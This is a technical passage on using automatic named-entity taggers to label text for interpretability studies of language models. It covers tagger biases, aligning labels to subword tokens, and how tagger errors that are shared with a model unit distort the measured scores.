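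Capital letters can't explain these differences, because the replacement names were capitalized too and the BERT tagger was an uncased version, which converts its input to lower case. *Entity-Switched Datasets* therefore provides unusually good evidence that taggers use familiarity as a separate cue. Even after removing every effect of capital letters from a study, a researcher could still have a tagger that misses one Vietnamese name in five but finds names like John Smith.

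When the researchers also replaced the names of places and organisations with Vietnamese ones, F1 over all types fell from 94.4 to 88.2 for BERT and from 91.2 to 73.6 for the word-vector tagger. The word-vector tagger labelled the newspaper Tien Phong as a person, although the word "newspaper" came immediately before it. This mistake does no harm to a hypothesis function that only separates entities from other tokens, since the token still gets a 1, but it matters for a study of whether a unit distinguishes people from organisations.

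### Names from different groups

The distinction between a missed name and a wrong type also helps in interpreting two audits of widely used taggers. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019) tests Flair, Stanford's CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy 2.1 on first names from 139 years of US census data. It puts each name into nine templates, ranging from the name alone to sentences where the named person does something only a person would do. The taggers more often failed to label a name as a person when it was a woman's than when it was a man's.

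*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) compares how accurately taggers recognise names associated with different ethnic groups in otherwise identical sentences. All but one of the taggers were most accurate on White names. The exception used ELMo, a language model that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. It was most accurate on Muslim men's names, and its accuracy varied less between groups than any other tagger's. The names it did worst on included Jana and Santiago, which it tended to label as places. It labelled Salma as a person in 51% of cases and as a place in 36%.

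A binary hypothesis function would count all those place labels as correct, so these audits overstate the problem for some studies. But a probe that predicts entity types could learn this kind of label error. Comparisons of how well a language model represents men's and women's names need particular care, because a gap in the tagger's accuracy could look like a gap in the model.

### Text without capital letters

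*ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on capitals. A BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo, trained on CoNLL-2003, scored an F1 of 92.45 on the original test set and 34.46 on the same text in lower case. The accuracy of a part-of-speech tagger of similar design fell much less on its own test set, from 97.85 to 88.66.

A tagger trained without capitals can find names almost as well as one that uses them. When the researchers put the training text in lower case too, F1 was 89.32, only three points below the original tagger's score with capitals. The original tagger lost 58 points when capitals were removed. Most of the information needed to find names was in the rest of the text, but the original tagger hadn't learned to rely on that information alone.

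*Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan, 2019) reports the same kind of test on three taggers and also tests text entirely in capitals. One of the three is a linear tagger, the CRF from CoreNLP, which uses hand-made features.

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | Lower case | Capitals | OntoNotes | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CRF | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
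| BiLSTM-CRF | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| With ELMo | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |

Text in capitals reduces the performance of taggers trained on OntoNotes far more than that of taggers trained on CoNLL. One likely reason is that CoNLL-2003 contains many headlines in capitals, so a tagger learns to handle them. Even so, the BiLSTM-CRF trained on CoNLL-2003 missed "OHIO" in an angry tweet, although "Ohio" occurs 15 times in its training data.

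A later attempt to repeat the 2019 experiment makes the size of the effect less certain. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, obtained an F1 of 81.47 on the lower-case test set, compared with 34.46 in the original. They couldn't find the original named-entity code, so they adapted another implementation, which used GloVe word vectors instead of ELMo. They could not firmly explain the gap, but suggested that taggers may be unstable on text so unlike their training data.

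The change from ELMo to GloVe is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining* (Mayhew, Gupta and Roth, 2020) also used GloVe in a BiLSTM-CRF, and its F1 fell from 90.2 to 24.3 on lower-case text, while Bodapati and colleagues' version without ELMo fell to 0.4. F1 dropped in every experiment, but the lower-case scores range from 0.4 to 81.47 for taggers of broadly similar design. None of these scores is therefore a safe estimate for a different tagger.

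The 2020 experiment is the most informative for users of spaCy. Its GloVe vectors ignored case, so "London" and "london" had the same word vector, and only the character-level part of the input changed. The tagger still failed on most names. spaCy's features are similarly split: lowercasing changes PREFIX and SHAPE but not NORM. The experiment shows that a tagger can fail on lowercased names even when part of its input ignores case, though it doesn't prove that spaCy fails to the same degree.

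*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* has the closest test of spaCy itself. Accuracy on names without capitals was between 3% and 30%, and the off-the-shelf CoreNLP and spaCy taggers did particularly badly. The gap between ethnic groups disappeared because the taggers missed nearly all the names. That audit dates from 2020, before spaCy's RoBERTa pipeline, and the other experiments are older or use older designs. Current transformer taggers may handle missing capitals better. A researcher can check this with little effort by converting a few hundred hand-labelled sentences to lower case and running the chosen tagger on both versions.

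These tests mostly measure missed names and give much less evidence of how often a tagger marks a capitalised word that isn't a name, such as the first word of a sentence. German capitalises every noun, so a capital letter is weak evidence for a name, but a word without one is almost never a name. In lower case, the F1 of Bodapati and colleagues' German BiLSTM-CRF still fell from 79.5 to 6.5. A tagger that needs a capital to mark a word as a name would produce this drop, but the result doesn't show whether a capital alone is enough.

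Retraining can reduce a tagger's dependence on capital letters with little loss of accuracy. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth put a random half of the training sentences in lower case and got an F1 of 91.68 on ordinary text and 89.05 on lower-case text. The tagger that is given only lower-case text is also a good choice for a study of capital letters, despite its slightly lower F1 of 89.32, because changing the capitals in a sentence can't change the labels it assigns. It will still miss some names. For example, Bodapati and colleagues' case-blind tagger failed to recognise "Raging Waters" as a place.

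Arabic has no capital letters, so taggers can't use them as a cue, but other features of Arabic data also make tagging harder. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) describes rich word formation, subword vocabularies that fit the language badly, and inconsistent annotation. It cites an F1 of 84.2 for the Arabic model AraBERT, compared with about 92.4 for BERT in English. That gap cannot be attributed to the lack of capitals alone, and silver labels with more errors also create problems.

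### New genres and varieties of English

Published F1 scores are measured on test text that resembles the training text, and scores on other writing can be much lower. Each tagger in this table was trained on CoNLL-2003.

| Study | Tagger | F1 on CoNLL-2003 | New text | F1 on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, Yang and colleagues | BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | Wikipedia | 63.6 |
| Agarwal, Yang and colleagues | BERT | 92.5 | Wikipedia | 75.2 |
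| Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth | BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.45 | Tweets, types ignored | 58.63 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.0 | Tweets | 31.6 |

The figures of 58.63 and 31.6 for tweets don't conflict, because they come from different datasets and Mayhew and colleagues gave credit for finding an entity regardless of its type. Some of the loss may also come from differences between annotation guidelines. If the new dataset labels something as an entity that CoNLL-2003 doesn't, a tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 will lose points for following the CoNLL-2003 guidelines.

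Unfamiliar names explain part of the drop. The simple table of training words had a recall of 56.6 on CoNLL-2003 but only 28.5 on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia repeats far fewer of the names in the training data. Differences in capitalization probably explain another part. Mayhew, Gupta and Roth trained a program on Wikipedia to restore capitals to lower-case text, and used its F1 as a rough measure of how closely each dataset follows standard capitalization. It scored 79.9 on OntoNotes, 64.3 on CoNLL-2003 and 47.0 on WNUT17, a dataset of social media posts. Even edited news sometimes departs from the standard, as in a CoNLL-2003 sports table where "Hartford 4 BOSTON 2" uses capitals to mark the home team.

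Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth raised their tagger's score on tweets from 58.63 to 64.69 by retraining it with half the sentences in lower case, and to 66.14 by adding a lower-case copy of all the training data. Capitalization was therefore part of the problem with tweets, but most of the gap remained.

Chanthran and colleagues tested newer taggers on English-language news from Malaysia, running each library's highest-scoring OntoNotes model on 30 sentences they had labelled by hand. spaCy had an F1 of 0.58, Flair 0.55, the Malaysian library Malaya 0.55 and Stanford's Stanza 0.43. All four were weak on places and events. A tagger with an F1 of 0.90 on OntoNotes may therefore do much worse on other news, even when it is professionally written in English.

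Thirty sentences is a very small sample. The test may also be harder than typical Malaysian news, because the researchers were interested in names that mix English with Malay and other languages. Human annotators didn't find the material easy either, with pairs agreeing at an average F1 of 0.818 over the entity types on the larger dataset the team later built. The ranking of the four libraries is too uncertain to use, but the result is a strong reason to check any tagger on the text a study will use.

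### Mistakes in the gold labels

Taggers also learn from human annotators' mistakes in training data, and they lose points when their correct answers differ from mistaken labels in test data. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) had five annotators recheck the CoNLL-2003 test set for *CrossWeigh*, with two people checking each sentence and a final review of all disagreements. They corrected 186 of 3,453 sentences, or about 5.4%. The original labels marked China as a person in "JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT", and elsewhere marked only "Sporting" in the name of the football club Sporting Gijon.

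Flair's F1 rose from 92.87 on the original test set to 93.89 on the corrected one, and the other five taggers improved by similar amounts. Errors in the test set therefore accounted for about a seventh of the gap between Flair's original score and 100. The taggers are slightly more accurate than their original scores suggest, but similar errors in a public gold corpus can also distort the evaluation of a unit or probe.

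A tagger can learn to repeat mistakes in its training data. If annotators often label "Chicago" as a place in sentences about its basketball team, a tagger may learn to label every winning team as a place. Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes by training taggers on part of the data and comparing their predictions with the labels on the rest. They removed training sentences that shared a name with the held-out part, so that a tagger couldn't rely on having seen the name. In a random sample of 100 sentences flagged this way, 27 contained real mistakes. Giving flagged sentences less weight in training raised Flair's F1 on the corrected test set from 93.89 to 94.18.

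This small gain suggests that scattered annotation mistakes aren't a major source of tagger error on CoNLL-2003. The current spaCy and Flair models were trained on OntoNotes, which may have a different error rate. Consistent mistakes would also be harder to find with this method, since a tagger trained on other sentences with the same mistake would predict the same wrong label.

### When the tagger shares a model with the study

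Suppose a researcher wants to know whether RoBERTa represents named entities, and labels the text with spaCy's transformer pipeline because it has the highest F1 of spaCy's English taggers. That pipeline contains a version of RoBERTa-base. The researcher would then be training a probe on RoBERTa-base to predict the output of a classifier that uses nearly the same activations.

Let f(x) be RoBERTa's activations for a text x. The tagger's labels are g(f′(x)), where g is the entity recogniser and f′ is a copy of f trained further on OntoNotes. The probe is a simple function of f(x) trained to predict g(f′(x)). If f′ were identical to f, the probe's score would only measure how well it imitates g. A high score would show that the activations contain the information the tagger used, which is already known.

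In practice, f′ and f differ. According to the spaCy documentation, pipeline components can fine-tune a shared transformer to their tasks. Some of what the tagger relies on may therefore be absent from the original RoBERTa, so a high probe score isn't guaranteed. But fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so gaps in what RoBERTa learned from its pretraining text may well remain.

Those gaps can produce shared errors. For example, a text might contain 100 name tokens, ten of which are rare surnames that RoBERTa represents much like common nouns. If the tagger and the probe both miss only those ten, the probe's recall is 100% against the silver labels but would be 90% against gold labels. The researcher would learn nothing about the names that RoBERTa handles worst. The same concern applies to the BERT clusters of Dalvi and colleagues.

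Flair's large tagger is a better choice for studying RoBERTa-base because it is built on XLM-RoBERTa-large, which has different weights, a different vocabulary and multilingual training text. The two models still have much the same architecture and training method. spaCy's small and large pipelines contain no transformer, so they are more independent of RoBERTa, though the small one loses about five points of F1. That loss is probably acceptable in a study of RoBERTa, because mistakes unrelated to RoBERTa are easier to detect and correct than mistakes it shares.

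For a study of GPT-2, either transformer tagger avoids the direct problem. Some overlap remains, because RoBERTa's training text included an open imitation of GPT-2's web training data. Both models will have been trained on names that are common on the web, and may have difficulty with names that are rare there. No choice of tagger removes this overlap entirely, since nearly every modern tagger starts from vectors or models trained on large amounts of web text or Wikipedia.

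### Matching the tagger to the question

A good first step in choosing a tagger is to compare its training data with the study's text. The highest published F1 is a poor basis for the choice, since it is usually measured on other text and sometimes on the wrong entities. A tagger trained on OntoNotes is a sensible default for mixed web text because OntoNotes covers several genres. For tweets or informal chat, a tagger trained on social media, or on a mixture of ordinary and lower-case text, is likely to do better than one trained only on edited news.

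The entity types must also fit the question. A researcher who wants to study names should discard the seven value types from an OntoNotes tagger before building the hypothesis function, or a unit that responds to numbers will look like an entity unit. The researcher must also decide whether to count nationalities and religions as names. OntoNotes gives them their own type, CoNLL-2003 puts them under miscellaneous, and many readers wouldn't call "Italian" a name. Since these words are nearly always capitalized in English, including them makes a unit that detects names harder to distinguish from one that detects capital letters.

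Sometimes the requirements conflict. In a study of whether RoBERTa recognises names in lower-case forum posts, spaCy's transformer pipeline is a problem because it is also built on RoBERTa. The small pipeline takes capitals as an explicit input and was trained mostly on text that has them. The best option may be a new tagger, built without RoBERTa and trained on a copy of OntoNotes with half the text in lower case. This would address both problems, but it takes more work than downloading a pipeline and will probably lose some accuracy on ordinary text.

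## Running the tagger and matching its labels to model tokens

A tagger labels words, but a language model has activations for its own tokens, which are often only parts of words. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The researcher therefore has to transfer the tagger's labels to the model's tokens. The safest way is to use character positions in the original text, because both programs can report them. The steps are:

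1. Run the tagger on the whole document, exactly as its author wrote it.
2. Save the type of each entity and the positions where it starts and ends.
3. Tokenise the same text for the language model, and save the positions that each token covers.
4. Label every token that overlaps an entity.
5. Cut the tokens and their labels into context windows, the stretches of text that the model processes at one time.

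spaCy returns a list of entity spans and also copies each label to the words inside the span. The spans are the better starting point because they come with character positions.

### Matching by character position

In the invented sentence "We saw Eiffel Tower photos.", the tagger labels "Eiffel Tower" as a place. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el". Suppose each of the remaining words is a single token, and a word's first token includes the space before it, as in GPT-2. Character positions start at 0, and a token's end position is the position of the first character after it.

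| Token | Characters | BIO | IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0–2 | O | O |
| saw | 2–6 | O | O |
| E | 6–8 | B | I |
| iff | 8–11 | I | I |
| el | 11–13 | I | I |
| Tower | 13–19 | I | I |
| photos | 19–26 | O | O |
| . | 26–27 | O | O |

The tagger's span runs from 7 to 19. A token from a to b overlaps a span from s to e by this many characters:

max(0, min(b, e) − max(a, s))

The token "E" gets a label because its overlap is 8 − 7 = 1, while "photos" gets none because its overlap is 19 − 19 = 0.

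Labeling only tokens that lie entirely inside the span would miss the first token of nearly every name that follows a space. The token for "E", for example, begins with the space at position 6, which is outside the span. The first token usually contains the capital letter, so missing it would also make a unit that responds to capitals look worse than it is.

*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) matches GPT-2 tokens to spaCy words by character to find the most common part of speech for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The researchers made a list that gave the number of the spaCy word each character belonged to, or −1 for a space. They then matched each token to the word that covered most of its non-space characters. Both pieces of "purring" ("pur" and "ring") therefore got the label "verb". The same method works for entities if the list records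 which entity, if any, each character belongs to.

The tagger and the tokenizer must count positions in the same way. If one counts characters and the other counts bytes, every label after the first accented letter will be in the wrong place, because "é" is one character but takes two bytes in UTF-8. The mistake would not show up in English text without accents, and the errors would be concentrated in documents with foreign names.

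### Why cutting comes last

Text for language models often comes already divided into rows of tokens. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, the researchers decoded each row of 1,024 tokens into text and tagged the text. A row can end in the middle of a multi-byte character, and then the original tokens may not match the decoded text. They avoided this by tokenising the decoded text again and using the new tokens. In an interpretability study, the model must also run on the new tokens, or its activations won't line up with the labels.

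Tokenising again doesn't restore the missing part of a sentence, however. In *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) gave taggers the first word of a sentence, then the first two words, and so on, and recorded when each tagger changed an earlier label. The tasks included tagging named entities and parts of speech. Most changes affected the last word or the one before it, and the labels were much more stable if the tagger could see one or two further words first. BERT changed its labels more often than the older networks did.

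The labels of the last two words in a window are therefore unreliable if the researcher cuts the text before tagging it. The first few words may have the same problem, though the experiment removed text only from the right. If two words at each end are affected, that is about five tokens, or 0.5% of a 1,024-token window but 8% of a 64-token window. These errors would hardly change the most common part of speech for a token, but they could matter in a study with short windows.

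A cut can also separate "New" from "York". If the researcher labelled the tokens before the cut, both keep the correct label, but the model processes "York" without "New" before it. It is best to leave such names out of the scoring.

Another problem is that some corpora store text as separate words, splitting "don't" into "do" and "n't". Joining these with spaces produces "do n't" and puts a space before every full stop. Such text is unusual for both the tagger and the language model, so the researcher should use the original document if it still exists. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) describes a fallback for labels tied to these separate words. It aligns the old and new tokens by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A label on "pineapples" then passes to the pieces "pinea" and "pples". The method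 is approximate, so the researcher should check a sample by hand.

### BIO and IO labels

The BIO scheme marks the first token of an entity with B, its later tokens with I, and all other tokens with O. A full label usually includes the entity type, such as B-LOC for the start of a location. The IO scheme uses I for every token in an entity. The usual hypothesis function for entities is IO with 1 for I and 0 for O.

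IO labels work for testing whether a unit is active throughout names, while BIO labels are better suited to questions about boundaries, such as whether a unit fires when a name begins or whether a probe can detect where one name ends and the next starts. In "the Jordan Syria border", IO gives both place names the same label, so the labels don't show that there are two names.

If the model's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" in "Eiffel Tower" into three tokens, copying the tagger's BIO label for "Eiffel" to each one gives B B B I, which wrongly describes three entities. It is safer to work from the entity's span, labeling its first token B and the rest I.

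The original CoNLL-2003 files use a variant of the BIO scheme in which B appears only when an entity directly follows another of the same type. If B were used to mark the start of a name, a unit that fired at the start of every name would seem wrong nearly every time. *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models* (2022) explains that spaCy's recogniser uses BILOU internally. This scheme adds L for the last token of an entity and U for a one-token entity. L and U are useful when scoring only the last token of each name, because together they mark all of those tokens.

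### Which pieces to count

Vig and Belinkov gave each word's spaCy label to all of its pieces. This made sense for their study of attention, because a head can attend to any piece. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also labels BERT's pieces without first averaging them into words.

Other researchers score only the first piece of each word. Madureira and Schlangen did this with BERT, following the advice of BERT's developers. Scoring this way gives exactly one prediction per word, and BERT's activations at the first piece can include information from the rest of the word. A left-to-right model's activations can't include information from later pieces, so in "Eiffel" the activations at "E" contain nothing about "iff" or "el". The other pieces should be left out of the scoring, because labelling them 0 would penalise a unit for firing inside a name.

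The choice can change which unit looks best. Suppose that one unit fires on every token of a name, another on tokens with a capital letter, and a third only on the last token of a name. Their F1 scores on the Eiffel Tower sentence would be:

| Unit fires on | All pieces | First piece of each word | Last token of each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of a name | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Capital letters | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
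| Last token of a name | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The capital-letter unit scores highest when only the first piece of each name counts, because this rule discards "iff" and "el", the two tokens that show the unit isn't responding to the whole name. First-piece scoring is therefore a poor choice for a study meant to rule out capital letters as the explanation.

The disadvantage of counting all pieces is that a name split into many pieces has more influence on the score. Capitalization can also change the number of pieces. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, so the name counts twice as much if a researcher lowercases the text to test for surface cues. Scoring only the last token gives each name the same weight in both versions.

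Researchers often don't report which rule they used. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (Dukić and Šnajder, 2024) lists this among the missing details that make published tagging scores hard to compare.

### When the tagger has more context than the model

A tagger uses the words on both sides of a name, but in GPT-2 and most other large language models, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. In "flights from New York", the tagger can label "New" as part of a place because "York" comes next. The model's activations at "New" can't depend on "York", so a unit that responds to New York lacks the information it needs to fire there, even though the label is correct.

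A unit that responds to capital letters fires on "New", and the score counts this as a success. The difference in context therefore favours the explanation that the unit detects capitals, even when every label is correct. The tagger's own reliance on capitals favours the same explanation.

Dukić and Šnajder measured how much later context helps by fine-tuning two language models on CoNLL-2003, with and without the causal mask. Removing the mask from every layer raised F1 from 0.744 to 0.908 for Llama2-7B and from 0.756 to 0.927 for Mistral-7B. Using spaCy's parser, they also found that 59% of the labelled names' grammatical relations pointed to the right.

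However, Dukić and Šnajder scored only the first piece of each word. With the causal mask in place, a model would have to classify "Eiffel" from "E" and the words before it. Some of the improvement from removing the mask probably comes from seeing the rest of the same word, so the results overstate the importance of the words that follow.

Scoring at the last token of the span avoids much of the problem, because by then the model has processed the whole name. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) give the example of "New York Film Festival", which is an event, though a probe applied at "York" will reasonably predict a place. They therefore gave the whole name the type predicted at its last token. With the correct spans supplied, their probes on GPT-2 XL predicted types from the last token with an F1 of 95.5 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.7 on OntoNotes.

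Similar probes that had to label every token separately reached F1 scores of only 71.1 and 64.4, but that task was much harder because the probes also had to find the names and get every token right. The high scores at the last token are still good evidence that its activations contain the entity's type, although the probes had a hidden layer and might find information that a linear probe would miss.

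Feucht and colleagues found that the last token of a name also differs from other tokens in what it represents. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations. After the early layers, the probes became much less accurate at the last token of a name but not at other tokens, as if the model had replaced the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. They saw the same pattern for names that spaCy had found in Wikipedia articles. A probe trained on all pieces of a name therefore has to handle two different kinds of activation.

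Ordinary words that split into several tokens showed the same drop at their last token. If the comparison tokens come from anywhere in ordinary words, a unit that responds to the end of any long word could look like a name unit. The researcher should compare the last tokens of names with the last tokens of other words, including words that split into several tokens.

A model can sometimes recognise a name before its last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower. A researcher who wants to know when recognition happens should report separate scores for the first, middle and last tokens.

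Even at the last token, the text so far doesn't always determine whether the name is complete, since "New York" might continue with "Film Festival". Popovič and Färber detected spans better when they waited for the next token. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) built a small probe to find the boundaries of names from the activations at both the last token and the one after it. For questions about boundaries, it makes sense to score both positions.

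Last-token scoring doesn't help when the important context comes after the name. In Popovič and Färber's example, "Harry Potter is a book title", the correct type is a work of art, but nothing up to "Potter" favors that type over a person. This matters only for studies of entity types. There, the researcher could rerun the tagger on the text up to the end of each name and set aside the names whose type changes. Some changes would only reflect the tagger's difficulty with incomplete text. Madureira and Schlangen made taggers more stable by training them on shortened sentences. For BERT, this lowered entity F1 on full sentences only from 93.5 to 92.5.

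### Signs of a bad alignment

A simple first check is to join the labelled tokens of each name and compare the result with the text the tagger marked. The researcher should also count the names that could not be matched. Dukić and Šnajder, for example, reported discarding 13 phrases when they matched labelled phrases in restaurant reviews to spaCy's words.

| Sign | Likely cause | Possible innocent explanation |
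|---|---|---|
| A label on a token that is only a space | The overlap rule counts spaces as part of a name | A line break in the middle of a name |
| A label on punctuation | The end position is one character too late | The name includes punctuation, as in "U.N." |
| A name that starts inside a word | The rule missed the first token, or the positions have shifted | A prefix, as in "anti-Soviet" |
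| A jump in the share of name tokens at window edges | The researcher tagged the text after cutting it | Documents start there, and their titles contain many names |

The researcher can check the window edges by calculating the share of windows that have a name token at each position. If cuts fall at arbitrary points in the documents, this share should be about the same at every position. With 10,000 windows and a true share of 10%, chance alone would typically move the figure at one position by about 0.3 percentage points, so a drop to 8% at the last position would clearly indicate an error. The calculation should leave out special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a text, because they correspond to no characters in the document. If the researcher adds such a marker to the tokens but not to the labels, every label in the window will be one position too early.

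## How tagger errors change the measured score

Even when every label is on the right token, some labels are wrong because the tagger made a mistake. How a mistake affects a unit's score depends on the unit's activation at that token. In the sentence about Ekeus, the tagger missed the surname, and the invented unit's reduction in variance was 0.97 with the gold labels but 0.52 with the tagger's. If the activation at "Ekeus" were 0.2 instead of 0.8, because the language model didn't recognise the surname well either, the score would be 0.68 with the gold labels and 0.94 with the tagger's. The unit would be worse at detecting names, but the tagger's labels would give it a higher score than before.

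### Splitting the score into two parts

Let Y be the truth about a token (1 if it belongs to an entity, 0 if not), S the silver label and N the unit's activation. The covariance of N and S is the average product of their deviations from their means. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, σN and σS. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits the covariance in two:

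Cov(N,S) = Cov(E[N|Y], E[S|Y]) + E[Cov(N,S|Y)]

E[N|Y] is the unit's mean activation on tokens with a given true label, so the first part compares entity tokens as a group with all other tokens. The second part concerns differences among tokens with the same true label. It is positive if, for example, the unit activates less strongly on names the tagger misses than on names it finds.

Because Y has only two values, the group means lie on a straight line. E[N|Y] equals a constant plus Y times the slope Cov(N,Y)/Var(Y), and E[S|Y] has the slope Cov(Y,S)/Var(Y). The covariance of the two lines is the product of the slopes times Var(Y), or Cov(N,Y)·Cov(Y,S)/Var(Y). Dividing everything by σN·σS gives:

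corr(N,S) = corr(N,Y)·corr(Y,S) + E[Cov(N,S|Y)]/(σN·σS)

The factor corr(Y,S) measures how well the tagger labels this text, and any mistake brings it below 1. If the tagger's errors are independent of the unit's activation among tokens with the same true label, the second term is zero and the score only shrinks. The second term is positive when the unit and the tagger make the same errors. It can be negative if the unit is strongest on the names that the tagger misses.

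In the sentence about Ekeus, the correlation between the true and silver labels, corr(Y,S), is 0.73. The unit's original activation at the surname, 0.8, equals its mean over the three names, so the second term is zero. The unit's correlation is therefore 0.99 with the true labels but only 0.72 with the silver labels. If the activation at the surname were 0.2 instead, the correlation with the true labels would be 0.82, and the first term would be 0.82 × 0.73 = 0.60. The second term would add 0.37, raising the correlation with the silver labels to 0.97.

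The same result covers the reduction in variance, the score in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. β is again the share of tokens with the label 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the unit's mean activations on tokens labelled 1 and 0. The total variance of the activations is the average variance within the two groups plus β(1 − β)(μ₁ − μ₀)². The score is 1 minus the share of the variance within groups, which leaves:

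β(1 − β)(μ₁ − μ₀)² / var(v)

The covariance between the activations and the labels is β(1 − β)(μ₁ − μ₀), and the variance of the labels is β(1 − β). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives the expression for the score, so the score is the squared correlation between the activations and the labels. Independent errors therefore multiply the score by corr(Y,S)². In the example, 0.97 × 0.73² ≈ 0.52, which matches the observed score.

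*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines error independence for classifiers in a closely related way. For each true label, it scores each classifier's answers 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, subtracts that classifier's accuracy, multiplies the classifiers' differences together for each item, and averages the products. Errors are independent in a sample only if this average is zero for every label. For a unit that is either on or off, the second term above is the weighted average of these quantities across labels, divided by σN·σS. A weighted average of zero doesn't guarantee independence, because a positive value for names could offset a negative one for ordinary words.

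### A capital-letter unit and an entity unit

Two invented texts show how large the second term can be. Each has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 belong to entities. Text A resembles edited news, and text B resembles forum posts in which people often leave out capitals.

| Kind of token | Text A: tokens | Text A: tagger marks | Text B: tokens | Text B: tagger marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, capitalised | 900 | 855 | 500 | 475 |
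| Entity, lower case | 100 | 20 | 500 | 25 |
| Other, capitalised | 600 | 90 | 200 | 60 |
| Other, lower case | 8,400 | 0 | 8,800 | 0 |

One unit fires on exactly the capitalised tokens and the other on exactly the entity tokens, so the second is a perfect entity detector by definition.

| | Text A: capital unit | Text A: entity unit | Text B: capital unit | Text B: entity unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
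| F1, gold labels | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| F1, silver labels | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Correlation, gold labels | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| First term | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Second term | 0.14 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Correlation, silver labels | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

(The two terms for the capital unit in text B add up to 0.85 before rounding.)

In text A, the silver labels shrink the gap between the units by more than half, but the entity unit still scores higher. In text B, the capital unit scores much higher. A researcher with only silver labels would conclude that the model has a very good capital-letter detector and a mediocre entity detector, although the entity unit never makes a mistake.

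The entity unit can't gain from errors shared with the tagger because it makes no errors. Its activation is the same on every entity token, so the second term is zero and its silver score equals the tagger's score against the truth. A perfect entity detector therefore can't score above the tagger's accuracy.

Counting tokens shows why the order changes. The unit and the tagger disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is:

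unit errors + tagger errors − 2 × shared errors

In text A, the capital unit makes 700 errors and the tagger makes 215, with 170 errors common to both. The capital unit therefore differs from the tagger on 700 + 215 − (2 × 170) = 575 tokens, while the entity unit differs from the tagger on 215. In text B, the capital unit again makes 700 errors, but the tagger makes 560, with 535 common to both. The capital unit differs from the tagger on only 190 tokens, and the entity unit on 560.

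The tagger still labels 94.4% of the tokens in text B correctly, so its token accuracy is a poor indicator of the problem. The reversal doesn't depend on the tagger's higher error rates in text B. If it marked the same share of each kind of token as in text A, the capital unit would still score higher in text B, by 0.77 to 0.72, because the text has so many lower-case names. These error rates are invented, but some taggers in the published experiments on lower-case text lost far more of their F1.

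### Imperfect references in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. They often have to judge a new test against an imperfect reference standard, an older test that is sometimes wrong. The disease corresponds to Y, the older test to the tagger and the new test to the unit. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Two tests are conditionally dependent if their results are still related among people with the same true disease status, as when both miss the same patients.

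*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier correctly labelled 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives, and the imperfect reference correctly labelled 90% of each. In one version, the reference's errors were independent of the classifier's. In another, the classifier also mislabelled all 100 cases that the reference got wrong. The F1 scores and correlations below follow from Foody's counts.

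| | Perfect reference | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Only the classifier positive | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| Only the reference positive | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Both negative | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The correlation between this reference and the truth is 0.625. The formula therefore predicts 0.410 × 0.625 = 0.256 for independent errors, which matches the table. The shared errors add 0.47 to that. The reference is equally accurate in both versions, so a researcher can't tell from its accuracy alone whether the measured score is too low or too high.

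A classifier with no skill can even get a respectable score. Foody also took a classifier that was no better than a coin toss and scored it against a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases. When the classifier shared the reference's errors, its correlation with the reference reached 0.65, although its correlation with the truth was zero. This case is extreme, but text B resembles it in one respect, because the capital unit shares 535 of the tagger's 560 errors.

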